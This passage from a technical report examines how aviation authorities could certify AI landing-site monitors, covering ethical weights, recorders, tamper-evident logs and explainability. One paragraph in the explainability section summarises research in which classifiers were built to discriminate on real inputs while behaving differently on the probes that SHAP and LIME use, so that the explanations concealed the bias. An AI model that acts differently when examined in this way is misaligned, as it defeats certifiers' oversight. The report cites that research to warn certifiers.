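3. Someone has the authority to say that those constraints are right.
4. An authority can therefore certify ethical conduct.

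The conclusion is slightly too strong. If the premises are true, an authority can certify that an aircraft conforms to particular approved constraints, but not that it will act ethically, because it could obey every approved rule and still do something terrible that no rule covered. Safety certification has the same limit, since a certified aeroplane can still crash, so the limit is a reason to word the certificate carefully rather than refuse one.

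Certification requirements must be checkable, but only in a loose sense. Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations, and they call it a legal assessment more than a scientific one. Aviation already accepts judgement about things that can't be measured, such as how much an alert crew can be relied on to do. An ethical requirement therefore needs an agreed procedure that would lead two competent reviewers to the same answer most of the time, but it need not reduce to a pass-or-fail test on a computer.

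The procedure for verifying ethical constraints may have to cover a system's reasons as well as its behaviour. Fisher and colleagues contrast a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because this seems the only way to avoid an accident. Likewise, an aircraft might cross a no-fly zone to save its passengers or because its map is out of date. A tester who saw only the aircraft's track could not tell whether the crossing was justified or the result of a fault.

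### What programs have already shown

The premise that engineers can write down ethical constraints has the best support. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes an "ethical governor" for armed robots that sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon. The governor allows lethal force only if at least one obligation calls for the attack and no prohibition in the laws of war or the rules of engagement forbids it. It then searches for a way to carry out the attack that reduces harm to civilians and their property.

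Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor in simulated scenarios, including one in which enemy fighters had gathered in a cemetery. This showed that a program can apply written constraints to a proposed action before it happens, as a decision monitor must. The simulation supplied the facts the governor needed, such as what kind of place the target occupied, so it did not show that a real aircraft could determine them. The governor also had an easier default than an aircraft monitor would, because an armed drone can nearly always hold its fire, while an aeroplane without thrust has to land.

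Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues addressed the missing default in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016). Their program selects an option that breaks no ethical rule if there is one, and otherwise the option whose breach ranks as least serious. They used model checking to prove that the program never selects a worse option when, according to its own information, a better one is available. One example is the uncrewed aircraft that had to choose among fields and a road.

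The proof is stronger evidence than a simulation because it covers every case in the model. But it does not show that the program's information about the world is correct. If the camera reports a crowded field as empty, the program can choose that field without violating the proven property. Ranking harms by type is also coarse. If "harm to people" is one category, a field with one person in it ranks the same as a field with fifty.

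Human review becomes harder as the model grows. Four sites that may each be available or not give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and a panel could discuss all of them in an afternoon. Ten sites that may each be out of reach, empty or occupied give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. A computer can still check them all against the ranking, but the panel would have to approve the ranking itself and trust that it leads to acceptable choices in cases nobody has reviewed.

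The certification framework that Fisher and colleagues published in 2020 suggests where such a ranking belongs. It divides an autonomous system into three layers: reactions, rules and principles. On the landing aeroplane, the reactions layer would maintain the gliding speed, the rules layer would keep the aircraft out of restricted zones, and the principles layer would decide whether to cross a zone when every other site is worse. An authority could then approve the first two layers largely as it approves other software and focus its scrutiny on the third.

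The framework is a proposed way to organise the evidence, and it does not settle what the principles should be. Fisher and colleagues define a reliable system as one that meets its requirements consistently, "namely that it makes good decisions in all situations", but they leave what makes a decision good outside the scope of their work. A system that consistently meets its requirements will make good decisions only if those requirements are good.

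This work supports the premise for prohibitions and simple rankings, and for numerical limits to the extent that the aircraft can estimate the risk. It leaves open the most important question about weights, which is where their values come from.

### Who can approve the rules

A manufacturer might hope to avoid that question by having the monitor interfere as little as possible. This resembles one response to the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In its familiar form, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Some people think diverting it is worse than letting the five die. Overriding the AI resembles diverting the trolley, so intervening less might seem less blameworthy.

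The comparison with the trolley problem fails for a gliding aeroplane because it has no fixed track. If the monitor does nothing, the aeroplane goes where the network proposes, and the same manufacturer trained the network and decided when the monitor would not intervene. Deaths are also seldom certain under either option in an emergency. The designers are choosing how to distribute risk, usually years in advance and for a whole fleet, which looks more like setting public policy than deciding whether to divert one trolley.

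Aviation authorities have limited powers, though they are the obvious candidates to approve that policy. In its concept paper, EASA leaves any impact on jobs, society or democracy to another European or national authority, and it treats parts of accountability as outside its remit. One respondent to EASA's survey of aviation professionals went further, telling the agency never to regulate ethics on its own initiative because in a democracy "this is the business of the elected assemblies".

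That objection is strongest against weights. A legislature is unlikely to want to debate k for every type of aircraft, but it doesn't need to. Safety regulation already divides the work. Section 25.1309 requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", and the FAA's guidance defines that as one in a billion. A legislature could similarly decide that people on the ground deserve more protection than passengers, and leave an expert agency to propose the numbers and defend them in public. No EASA or FAA document described here contains such a principle, so the third premise is currently false for weights. It is closer to true for prohibitions and limits that existing law supports.

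Even a legitimate decision would apply in only one jurisdiction. Fisher and colleagues point out that cultures differ over what counts as a good decision. They report that German law at the time did not let drivers break the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation, on the argument that one should not endanger one person to save another. American flight rules, by contrast, let pilots break them as far as an emergency requires.

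A developer could store a different weight for each country in a parameter file. If k were 1 in one country and 5 in its neighbour, the aircraft in the earlier example would choose the park in the first and the reservoir in the second, and testers could verify both results. The authorities would still have to agree on which country's weight applies when an aircraft loses power over one and can land only in the other. Passengers might also reasonably want to know that their protection changed during the flight. A common international limit would be simpler to certify, but countries would have to compromise on a matter they have so far handled separately or not at all.

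Consent is a further difficulty because people on the ground, unlike passengers, never agreed to take any risk. But if individual consent were necessary, no aeroplane could fly over a town today. Societies allow overflight because public institutions set the safety rules, people can challenge those institutions, and the remaining risk is small and widely spread.

A landing function keeps the total risk small but, in an emergency, directs it at particular people according to a rule fixed beforehand. Pilots also direct risk at particular people, but each makes one decision under pressure and can explain it afterwards. A rule that always favoured passengers would repeatedly expose residents under a busy approach path. Those residents have not consented to the risk, which is a strong reason to publish the rule and give them a say in it. Their lack of consent does not rule out a legitimate rule,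 because every option, including having no rule, exposes somebody who was not asked.

### Assessing ethics on the ground

An authority can also examine a system's ethics during its design and introduction, without requiring the aircraft to make ethical judgements in flight. EASA takes this approach. Its 2023 roadmap listed how to include the ethics of AI in oversight as an open issue. In the concept paper that followed, EASA asks applicants for an "ethics-based" assessment of any system that uses machine learning.

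EASA suggests that applicants work through seven themes from the European expert group, which it calls "gears": human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability. It considers that compliance with its technical guidance answers most of the questions about oversight and all of those about robustness and transparency. Besides the assessment itself, it sets seven specific objectives. The applicant should:

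- avoid overreliance, emotional attachment, addiction and manipulation among users
- comply with data-protection law
- avoid unfair bias that could harm performance or safety
- tell users that they are dealing with AI and whether it records their personal data
- analyse effects on the environment and human health
- identify the new skills that users need
- assess the risk that users lose the skills they have.

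Some of these rules can be checked with ordinary tests. EASA considers reliance on a system excessive when users can no longer oversee it, and expects tests to verify that they still can. This works for an advisory system that ranks fields for a pilot, but it has no obvious application when both pilots are unconscious, a situation outside the concept paper's scope.

The objective on bias could protect people on the ground, although EASA did not write it with emergency landings in mind. Suppose the landing network overlooks people in 1 in 1,000 pictures of brick housing but in 1 in 100 pictures of informal settlements, which make up 5 per cent of the pictures. Its overall rate is

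0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00145.

The network would pass a limit of 0.002 while exposing one group to ten times the danger of the other. It would fail if the rate had to stay below 0.002 for each group separately. Few people would dispute this numerical ethical requirement, and testers can check it with methods they already have.

However, none of the objectives addresses how an aircraft should divide risk between its passengers and the people below, and the regulations EASA is now preparing may not either. *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, which Waller presented on EASA's behalf, lists wording for the rulemaking. One item requires that systems that cooperate with people, and their planned use, not present "socially unacceptable characteristics". This is much broader than the concept paper's objectives and much harder to check. Two reviewers could easily disagree about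 whether an air taxi that favours its passengers is socially unacceptable, and an applicant could not plan a test without some criterion from EASA. Waller's version of the bias objective is also no longer limited to bias that affects performance or safety, so it would extend to cases such as an unfair allocation of airport gates.

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli, McDermid and colleagues, 2023) takes a more demanding approach. It adapts the safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports claims and the claims support a conclusion about safety, to argue that using a system in its intended setting is ethically acceptable. The supporting claims cover the system's benefits, its harms, its effect on human autonomy, and whether the people affected share all of these fairly. Transparency supports the whole argument.

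A manufacturer that used this pattern for the landing-site function would have to name the groups involved, including passengers, people who live under flight paths and rescue crews, and state what each gains and risks. This would make clear that bystanders carry some of the risk and may get little in return. EASA's list of objectives does not require that comparison. But the pattern works only if somebody decides whom to consult and what to do when the groups still disagree. The question of who has that authority remains, though it is more manageable in this form.

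Assessment on the ground has advantages over an ethics monitor because people have time to argue, can consult those affected, and can decide not to build the function or not to fly it over a city. But it cannot fully replace the monitor's rules. If an assessment concludes that k should be between 1 and 3, this has no effect until somebody sets a value for k in the aircraft and shows that the software uses it.

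### What aviation professionals accept

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey on what people in aviation would accept from AI. The survey was open for three weeks and closed in January 2024. EASA sent it to its own AI community and shared it through digital channels. The 231 valid respondents were all aviation professionals who worked with AI or were affected by it. About 80 per cent were men, 78 per cent were senior staff, and 17 per cent worked for national aviation authorities.

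The respondents read eight imaginary cases and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. Across the cases, comfort averaged 4.58, acceptance 4.34 and trust 4.28, for an overall score of 4.4. EASA (2025) called the overall score "acceptance" in its press release, although it combines all three ratings. Allocating airport terminals to airlines scored highest, at 4.88. The case about controllers losing their skills to an automated system scored lowest, with comfort at 3.62.

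Although these averages do not show it, 171 of the 231 respondents (74 per cent) rejected at least one case, more than the "two thirds" stated in the report's summary. An average near the middle of the scale can mean that most people have no firm view or that two camps disagree. Responses to the case closest to a decision monitor look more like disagreement.

In that case, an AI system trained on earlier flights could take over during an approach and start a go-around, breaking off the landing and climbing away. Of the 188 people who rated their acceptance, 50 per cent leaned towards accepting the system, 34 per cent leaned against and 16 per cent had no opinion. Fourteen per cent refused outright and 13 per cent accepted fully. Comfort was higher, at 60 per cent, so some people were comfortable with the system but would not approve it.

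When asked what would change their minds, respondents who leaned against it most often named human oversight, followed by accountability. One asked, "Moral agency, will the crew be exempt from AI system errors?" Another argued that a pilot may sensibly continue an approach after exceeding one limit, and that an automatic system would increase the number of go-arounds. This concern corresponds to false overrides in the fault tree.

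Respondents agreed much more about regulation. Waller reports that in the six cases where EASA asked about it, the share in favour ranged from 80.5 per cent for terminal allocation to 98.3 per cent for working in a team with AI. Between 52 and 77 per cent wanted EASA to do the oversight. This is some support, at least among professionals, for having EASA enforce ethical rules. It is weaker support for letting EASA choose them, because EASA asked whether to regulate, not what the rules should be.

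The survey is even less useful for setting weights. Berlenga built the cases around concepts such as privacy, fair treatment, labour protection and accountability, and none required respondents to weigh passengers against people on the ground. EASA also deliberately treated AI as a tool and asked how people felt about using it, setting aside whether a machine could be a moral agent. One respondent proposed giving AI only roles in which a failure would have minor effects or none. That would keep ethical conflicts over life and death out of the software, but it would also rule out the landing-site function.

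A survey of the public may fill part of the gap. EASA opened one on 3 December 2026, according to ΠΤΗΣΗ's *Έρευνα της EASA για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στις πτήσεις* (2026), a Greek news report. It runs until 31 January 2027, so it has no results yet. It asks people to imagine a flight that involves AI, rate their comfort, trust and acceptance, and describe any ethical concerns. EASA is addressing it mainly to passengers. Many of them also live under flight paths, but they may answer differently when thinking about a journey than when thinking about an aircraft coming down in the local park.

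### Who answers for the choice

Approving a rule does not settle who is responsible when an aircraft follows it and somebody dies. The FAA holds designers and developers accountable for what an AI system does, so a manufacturer cannot blame the monitor.

The professionals in EASA's survey looked first to a different party, the organisation that deploys the AI system. In a case about a controller working alongside such a system, 34 per cent placed responsibility with that organisation and only 13 per cent with the human user. For accountability, Berlenga reports 39 per cent and 6 per cent respectively. The two views are compatible if each party answers for what it controls. An airline would then answer for flying an air taxi over a festival against the manufacturer's limits, and the manufacturer would answer for a reversed comparison in the code.

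Neither view quite fits a weight that a public authority has approved. On an ordinary flight, section 91.3 makes the pilot in command responsible for the aircraft and gives them final authority over it. When both pilots are unconscious, nobody on board can exercise that authority, and the designers have in effect exercised it in advance. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but it does not answer the question.

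The manufacturer could reasonably be held responsible for showing that the aircraft applies the approved weight correctly, and for warning the authority about the choices that weight leads to. The body that approved the weight would be responsible for the weight itself. If only the designers were responsible for it, they would have good reason to pick the number easiest to defend in court, and the people in the park would have no public body to complain to.

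## Recording and explaining overruled decisions

If a manufacturer is responsible for applying an approved weight correctly and a public body is responsible for the weight itself, someone has to find out after an accident which of them was at fault. Wreckage can show how hard an air taxi hit the water, but not why its software selected a lake over a field. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) calls flight recorders the only means of accounting for the aircraft movements and crew actions that are critical to finding a probable cause. After an overruled decision, investigators also have to account for the program that made the proposal and the one that rejected it.

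### What an investigator needs

In the air-taxi case, Khan and Yairi print a log with three entries: a rotor and battery fault occurs at 10.0 seconds, the AI chooses the field at 10.1, and the monitor overrides it and selects the lake at 12.0. The logged reason for the override is "minimizing public risk". An investigator could tell that the monitor intervened, but not whether its input data were correct or whether it calculated the scores properly.

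A fuller record might look like the one below. The safety indices, the weights, the penalty and the first three times come from the published case. The scores follow from that case's formula, and the other details are invented.

| Item | Sample entry | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Fault 10.0 s; proposal 10.1 s; override 12.0 s; flight controls accept new course 12.1 s | Whether the monitor acted soon enough |
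| Inputs | Rotor 3 failed; battery at 22% and falling; 12 people detected in field; camera image 4417 | Whether the monitor had the facts right |
| Options | Field: passengers 0.90, public 0.50, penalty 0.3, score 0.40. Lake: passengers 0.80, public 0.95, no penalty, score 0.875 | Whether the arithmetic was right and how close the choice was |
| Rule that fired | E-07: replace the proposal if another site scores higher | Why the monitor intervened |
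| Weights | Passengers 0.5; public 0.5 | Whether the aircraft used the approved values |
| Versions | Planner 4.2; monitor 2.1; weights file 17; map of 3 May | Which software and data to test |
| Messages | Cockpit display at 12.2 s: "People in field. Diverting to lake." No response | What the crew knew and whether they could have intervened |

Recording the options would have exposed the error in the published score for the field. Khan and Yairi's event manager stores more than their three-line log, including the alerts, the weights, any arbitration rule that applied, and the chosen action with its score. But it does not store the scores of the rejected options, so an investigator could not check the comparison. The pseudocode also places the logging instruction after the instructions that return a decision, so a program that followed it literally would finish before logging anything.

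Messages need their own entry because they may not match the real reason for an action. The King Air that landed itself in December 2025 announced "pilot incapacitation" while both pilots were conscious. An investigator with only the announcement would start with the wrong cause, but a record of the trigger would point to the loss of cabin pressure.

Investigators can also reconstruct some of a decision by replaying it. With a frozen, deterministic network, they could run the recorded image through the same version on the ground. This takes far more storage than a written record. An uncompressed colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels occupies about 6.2 megabytes. At ten images a second, a glide of 200 seconds would produce

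10 × 200 × 6.2 MB ≈ 12.4 GB.

If the recorder kept only the image behind each proposal, and the network made one proposal every 20 seconds, ten images would take about 62 megabytes.

### Three designs for the recorder

Large aeroplanes already carry crash-protected recorders. The current specification is EUROCAE's *ED-112B Minimum Operational Performance Specification for Crash Protected Airborne Recorder Systems* (2023). EUROCAE's *ED-112B Change1* (2025) amends it with new tests for deep-sea pressure and seawater immersion. Edition B also covers recording the information shown to the crew on electronic displays and the crew's use of switches, which would help establish what the pilots knew about a veto.

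American aircraft may not follow edition B soon. In the FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025), a committee of operators, manufacturers, unions and industry organisations advised the agency to base its flight-data requirements for new aeroplane types on the previous edition because the International Civil Aviation Organization had not adopted edition B.

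ED-350, which EUROCAE published in August 2026, would suit an air taxi better. It covers data from the aircraft, its command link and its control station. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for WG-118* (2025) explains that the recording requirements have to depend on the type of operation because these aircraft vary so much. EUROCAE's announcements of ED-112B and ED-350 do not mention rejected options or the rule behind a veto, so a manufacturer will probably have to define those entries itself.

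In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka addressed that gap by proposing that robots and autonomous systems carry an equivalent of the flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out why a robot acted as it did. The proposal is mainly about what to record, so an aircraft manufacturer could store the same data in a crash-protected recorder.

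Khan and Yairi expect that the FAA and EASA may one day require an "ethical black box", and they suggest their own log as a model. It sends frequent entries to Hyperledger Fabric, a ledger shared by approved organisations such as the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator. It also periodically sends a short summary to Ethereum, a public blockchain.

| Design | Records the reason for a veto | Survives a crash | Reveals later changes |
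|---|---|---|---|
| ED-112B recorder | If the manufacturer adds it | Yes, within the limits of its tests | Depends mainly on who has had custody |
| Ethical black box | Yes, this is its purpose | Depends on the memory it uses | Depends on the design |
| Khan and Yairi's log | Partly | Only entries that have left the aircraft or reached protected memory | Yes, if someone else holds a later hash |

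### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. If anyone changes a single letter of the file, the hash comes out completely different. The first step in building the chain is to calculate a hash for each entry. The second is to include the previous entry's hash in that calculation. For the air taxi's three entries,

h₁ = H(E₁ ‖ h₀)

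h₂ = H(E₂ ‖ h₁)

h₃ = H(E₃ ‖ h₂).

E is an entry, H is the hash function, ‖ means "joined to", and h₀ is an agreed starting value. (Khan and Yairi list an entry's hash as part of the entry itself. A programmer would have to leave it out of the calculation, or the hash would depend on itself.)

Suppose someone later alters E₂ so that the AI seems to have proposed the lake. The stored h₂ no longer matches the entry, but the forger can recalculate h₂ and then h₃, which depends on it. A computer can do this quickly even for a long chain. The alteration can be detected only if somebody else kept a copy of the original h₃. The same is true if the forger deletes the last entry, because the two that remain still form a valid chain. The shared ledger and the public summaries provide that copy.

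A matching outside copy is good evidence that nobody changed the entries after the copy was made, but not that the entries were correct when they were logged. The drone with the faulty satellite receiver would log the wrong position, and the chain would preserve that error. The chain also can't reveal an event that the program never logged.

Surviving the crash is a separate problem. Khan and Yairi cite delays of hundreds of milliseconds for Fabric and seconds to minutes for Ethereum. An aeroplane gliding down from 5,000 feet at 1,500 feet per minute reaches the ground in

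5,000 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 3.3 minutes.

If the log sent a public summary every ten minutes, an entire emergency could begin and end between two summaries. Khan and Yairi note that a lost connection could delay or fragment the log, and they call for buffering. But a buffer on the aircraft needs its own crash-protected memory. The camera images also need crash-protected memory, because the ledger holds only their hashes and nobody can rebuild an image from its hash.

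### Would a signed file be enough?

For most aircraft, a digital signature and one outside copy would serve the same purpose. The recorder would sign the last hash in the chain with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key could then confirm that the signature came from that secret key and that the entries had not changed since.

The main weakness is that whoever controls the secret key can sign a false version. A manufacturer could reduce this risk by locking the key in a tamper-resistant chip. The airline could also deposit the last hash with the accident investigation authority after each flight, which would serve the same purpose as posting it on Ethereum. If the aircraft crashes before the airline deposits the hash, investigators have to rely on the signature and on securing the recorder quickly.

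A blockchain is more useful when the parties cannot agree on who should hold the outside copy, as might happen with drone operators from several countries. Airline accidents already have official investigators who could hold it. For recording in light-aircraft operations, the committee that advised the FAA similarly recommended accepting cloud services that are secure, impartial and able to establish where the data came from, and did not ask for a blockchain.

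### What EASA and IEEE 7001 ask for

EASA's 2024 concept paper distinguishes three uses of recorded data. Airlines use it to monitor whether the AI system is safe in daily use, manufacturers to look for departures from its expected behaviour, and official investigators to reconstruct accidents. Only the investigators' data needs crash-protected memory. EASA often prefers that the AI system send its data to a dedicated recorder instead of storing it.

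Recording should start no later than the AI system does and continue while it operates. The records should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, find unexpected behaviour, and tell when communication between the system and its user broke down. EASA also wants records of whether inputs stayed within the operational design domain, whether outputs stayed within performance limits, and the learned component's confidence level. It does not explicitly ask for rejected options or the rule that fired, although investigators might recover both by replaying complete inputs.

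The manufacturer must also supply the tools and documents that make the recorded data readable. Reading the data is already a problem with ordinary recorders. AAIU (2025), a safety recommendation from Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit, concerned converting raw recorder data into usable flight parameters. EASA replied in January 2026 that it knew the problem well and had dealt with it thoroughly in a 2019 proposal. Investigators would need the edition of the rules that was on the aircraft to understand an entry such as "rule E-07" in a decision record.

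According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA defines explainability as giving people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an AI application produces its results. EASA separates explanations for engineers and investigators from those for users. A pilot with a few seconds to react needs to know that there are people in the field, while an investigator needs the scores. EASA's proposed third issue adds operations with no user present, where the record may be the only explanation anyone receives.

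IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets testable levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for specifying how much each group should be able to find out. The groups are users, the public and bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. EASA gives crews, air traffic controllers and their supervisors, and maintenance engineers as examples of people who need explanations during operations. A manufacturer that also used IEEE 7001 would have to consider what the people in the field can learn about the rule that protects or endangers them. The standard is not specific to aviation, so an applicant would need the authority's agreement to use it as certification evidence.

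### Rule traces and estimated reasons

When a fixed rule causes a veto, the monitor can record the rule's number and the values it compared. This rule trace gives the actual reason for the veto, provided the program writes it from the same calculation that made the decision. If a network supplied one of the values, such as the number of people in the field, the trace does not show how the network computed it.

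Khan and Yairi would add estimates from SHAP or LIME, which fits a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour near a single input. In their no-fly-zone example, the record already gives the zone as the reason for the override. The record would be clearer without the SHAP figures, which put wind speed first and could lead a reader to conclude that wind mattered most.

Even an exact SHAP calculation depends on what the decision is compared with. In a weighted sum like the landing score, each term contributes its weight times its difference from a chosen baseline. The table breaks down the lake's score against two baselines, the field and an ideal site that is perfectly safe for everyone.

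| Term | Compared with the field | Compared with an ideal site |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger safety | 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.90) = −0.05 | 0.5 × (0.80 − 1.00) = −0.10 |
| Public safety | 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.50) = +0.225 | 0.5 × (0.95 − 1.00) = −0.025 |
| Bystander penalty | +0.30 | 0 |
| Difference in score | +0.475 | −0.125 |

Both columns are correct, but the bystander penalty matters most in the first and has no effect in the second, so the record would have to state the baseline.

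Explanations of a network can mislead more seriously, because SHAP and LIME typically work by feeding it altered inputs and observing the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) by building classifiers that discriminated by race on real data but not on the altered inputs, so the explanations hid the discrimination. These classifiers were designed to deceive, so the experiment does not show how often explanations of an honestly trained network are wrong, but it does show that a certifier cannot treat a reassuring explanation as proof. Khan and Yairi cite a review in which explanations improved users' trust in health-monitoring models, but they acknowledge that researchers still lack good measures of an explanation's quality, so users may well trust one that is wrong.

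Exact SHAP calculations can also take too long. They generally consider every subset of the inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. If the model needs one millisecond per subset, a computer could cover ten inputs (1,024 subsets) but not eleven (2,048) in the 1.9 seconds between the air taxi's proposal and the override. Twenty inputs would take more than 17 minutes. Some models, including weighted sums, allow shortcuts, but for large networks engineers usually settle for approximations.

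Khan and Yairi attach explanations to alerts before logging them, so a slow calculation would delay the log entry, and a crash during the delay could prevent it from being written. The monitor should log the rule trace immediately, and investigators should run SHAP later on the ground, where they can test its explanations. If SHAP points to glare in one corner of an image, they can mask that corner, run the network again and see whether its output changes.

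### Privacy and liability

A full decision record could include the voices and actions of the crew, as well as pictures of people on the ground who never agreed to be filmed. The committee that advised the FAA opposed mandatory cockpit image recorders for airliners but supported them for commercial helicopters. It cited British research that found crews may consider recording their faces intrusive, and that people perform complex tasks worse when someone monitors them. The committee's chairs also warned that aircraft fly to countries where American limits on the use of recordings do not apply.

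The committee added that images are persuasive and easy to misinterpret, so investigators should check them against other evidence. This also applies to images from the monitor's own camera. A person who studies an image for an hour after an accident may see a child at the edge of the field whom no system could have detected in two seconds.

Khan and Yairi store only hashes of raw images and passenger identifiers on the ledger. Hashing does not protect data that people can guess. Anyone with access to the ledger can find a six-digit booking number by hashing all million possibilities and looking for the match. The programmer can prevent this by adding a long, secret random value to the data before hashing it.

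The same record may become evidence in court. EASA points out that official safety investigations aim to prevent accidents, not to establish individual responsibility, but courts and insurers conduct their own inquiries. A manufacturer that fears these inquiries has a reason to record as little as possible, so the authority should set the record's minimum contents.

Khan and Yairi worry that logging an option as "unethical" could create liability, which neutral wording would partly address. An entry such as "field, score 0.40, not selected" is neutral, and a planner has to evaluate the field before rejecting it. A complete record can also protect the manufacturer. If it shows that the inputs were accurate, the arithmetic was correct and the approved weights were used, a family's objection to the choice of the lake is a complaint against the body that approved the weights.

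## What a combined standard would have to add

No aviation body is responsible for approving such weights, and an applicant can satisfy both DO-178C and ARP4761A without seeking approval for them. Khan and Yairi's proposed standard could fill this gap, but they describe it in a single sentence, as a possible extension of either document. The gaps it could fill depend on the form it takes.

### Four possible forms

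The quickest route is for an applicant to agree on an approach with the regulator for a single product, without a combined standard. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), an applicant may propose an alternative to DO-178C if it meets the regulations and ensures an equivalent level of software safety. EASA then approves the alternative for that product. The FAA can reach a similar agreement through an issue paper, as it did for the Collins cruise-level adviser. Such an agreement could cover every gap in one project, including how to count people in a field, and it suits a technology that few people have tried to certify. In *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development*, Neophytides (2026) recommends approaching regulators early, deploying AI in small steps and keeping a deterministic fallback, all of which an applicant can do without a combined standard.

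The weakness of negotiating separately is that two air-taxi makers could fly aircraft with conflicting priorities over the same city, one designed to favour its passengers and the other to favour the people below.

A supplement to DO-178C would give every applicant the same guidance. RTCA already publishes several, including DO-332 on object-oriented programming and DO-333 on formal methods. Each adapts DO-178C's objectives to a technique for writing or checking programs. A supplement for monitors could explain how to test a file of weights or prove that the monitor always produces an answer.

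The DO-178C supplement could not define harm, because programmers receive that definition with their requirements. If the requirement is to minimise deaths among occupants, the supplement would help programmers show that the program counts occupants correctly, but the program would still ignore deaths among people on the ground.

Software assurance is also the part of the process that least needs changing. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. The paper presumably excludes the two 737 MAX accidents because the fault lay in what Boeing required MCAS to do. A software supplement would not have corrected that requirement.

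DO-297 is an example of a standard that adds to existing ones without replacing them. Many airliners use integrated modular avionics, in which several functions run on shared computers. DO-178C covers each program and DO-254 the electronics, while DO-297 addresses whether the functions work together safely on one platform. The FAA's *AC 20-170* explains how a manufacturer can obtain an acceptance letter for one component and reuse that component later. EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* adds guidance on topics such as configuration files, which resemble a monitor's file of weights.

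A layer for decision monitors could cover the connections between the network, the monitor, the backup and the weights, much as the draft ARP6983 does for learned components. A manufacturer might then reuse an accepted monitor program in another aircraft. Reusing the weights would be harder to justify, because weights that suit a drone over farmland may be unacceptable for an air taxi over a city.

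Only a new recommended practice alongside ARP4761A would apply early enough to deal with harm, because engineers would use it during the hazard assessment, before anyone writes software requirements. They would define what counts as a bad decision, count the people outside the aircraft and set limits on the monitor's errors. The practice could give them only a method, though, because a committee of engineers has no mandate to decide how to weigh a passenger's safety against a bystander's.

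The best arrangement is probably a recommended practice for harm and error limits, with a small addition covering the connections between components. A monitor with fixed rules would not need a supplement to DO-178C. Project-specific agreements are likely to come first, because they need no committee and would give those who later write a standard experience to draw on.

### Seven missing objectives

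Whatever its form, a combined standard would need objectives that existing guidance omits or covers only in part. The seven objectives in this table are a synthesis made for this report, and no authority or standards committee has proposed them as a set.

| Objective | Evidence | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Define decision failures, counting people outside the aircraft | A hazard assessment that reports the harm to each group | Aviation authority |
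| Approve the rules and weights | Records of consultation, and a list of the choices each rule leads to | A public body with the legal power to set them |
| Limit missed detections and false overrides | Error rates from tests with both bad and good proposals | Aviation authority |
| Keep the monitor's data independent | A trace of each input to its original source | Aviation authority |
| Resolve conflicts within a guaranteed time | Analysis and tests of the longest possible delay | Aviation authority |
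| Provide an action when every option breaks a rule | Proof that the monitor always returns an action | Public body for the ranking, aviation authority for the proof |
| Control changes to rules in service | A comparison of decisions before and after the change | Whoever approved the original rule, and the aviation authority for installation |

### Defining a bad decision and approving the rule

Suppose the air taxi's camera misses 12 people in the field and the monitor accepts a landing there. The monitor applied its rule correctly to the data it had, so the programmers made no mistake. But the landing endangers 12 people, so the hazard assessment should count it as a decision failure. Engineers should therefore judge decisions by the actual conditions when they calculate risk, and by the recorded data when they look for software errors.

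The definition of a decision failure also has to refer to an approved rule. If the rule ranks the lake first and two passengers drown there, the monitor has not committed a decision failure, although the public body may want to reconsider the rule.

IEEE 7000 provides a procedure for writing such rules. ISO and IEC adopted its text as part of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). A project team first describes how and where people will use the system. It then asks a wide range of stakeholders about harms and benefits, using three ethical theories: utilitarianism (consequences), virtue ethics (character) and duty ethics (obligations). Management ranks the values behind the answers. The team checks the ranked values against the law and international ethical guidelines, then derives requirements that engineers can trace into the design.

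Residents might object that they never agreed to accept the risk of an emergency landing by the air taxi. The team could respond by requiring the aircraft to choose a site without bystanders unless that lowers the passengers' chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. In Khan and Yairi's case, the lake lowers it by 10 points, from 0.90 to 0.80, so the aircraft would choose the lake. With a limit of 5 points, it would choose the field. Residents and passengers could debate whether the limit should be 5 or 15 points much more easily than they could debate a penalty of 0.3.

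IEEE 7000 does not help choose between those limits. Its processes "do not prescribe what is ethical and what is unethical", and it leaves the details of safety to other standards. It also has the organisation's top management rank the values. That may be reasonable for many products, but an air-taxi company earns its money from passengers and nothing from the people in the field, so a public body should set the limit, using the company's IEEE 7000 records as evidence. The procedure works best when the developers know where people will use the system, so a company that sells an air taxi worldwide may need to consult people in each market.

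### Limits on both errors

Suppose the air taxi has to meet the airliner target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and engineers give half of that to missed detections and half to false overrides. For illustration, emergencies occur once in 100,000 flight hours, the planner proposes a bad site in one emergency out of 100, and every bad site that the monitor accepts leads to a catastrophe. The limit on missed detections is then

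10⁻⁵ × 0.01 × P(missed detection) = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰

P(missed detection) = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

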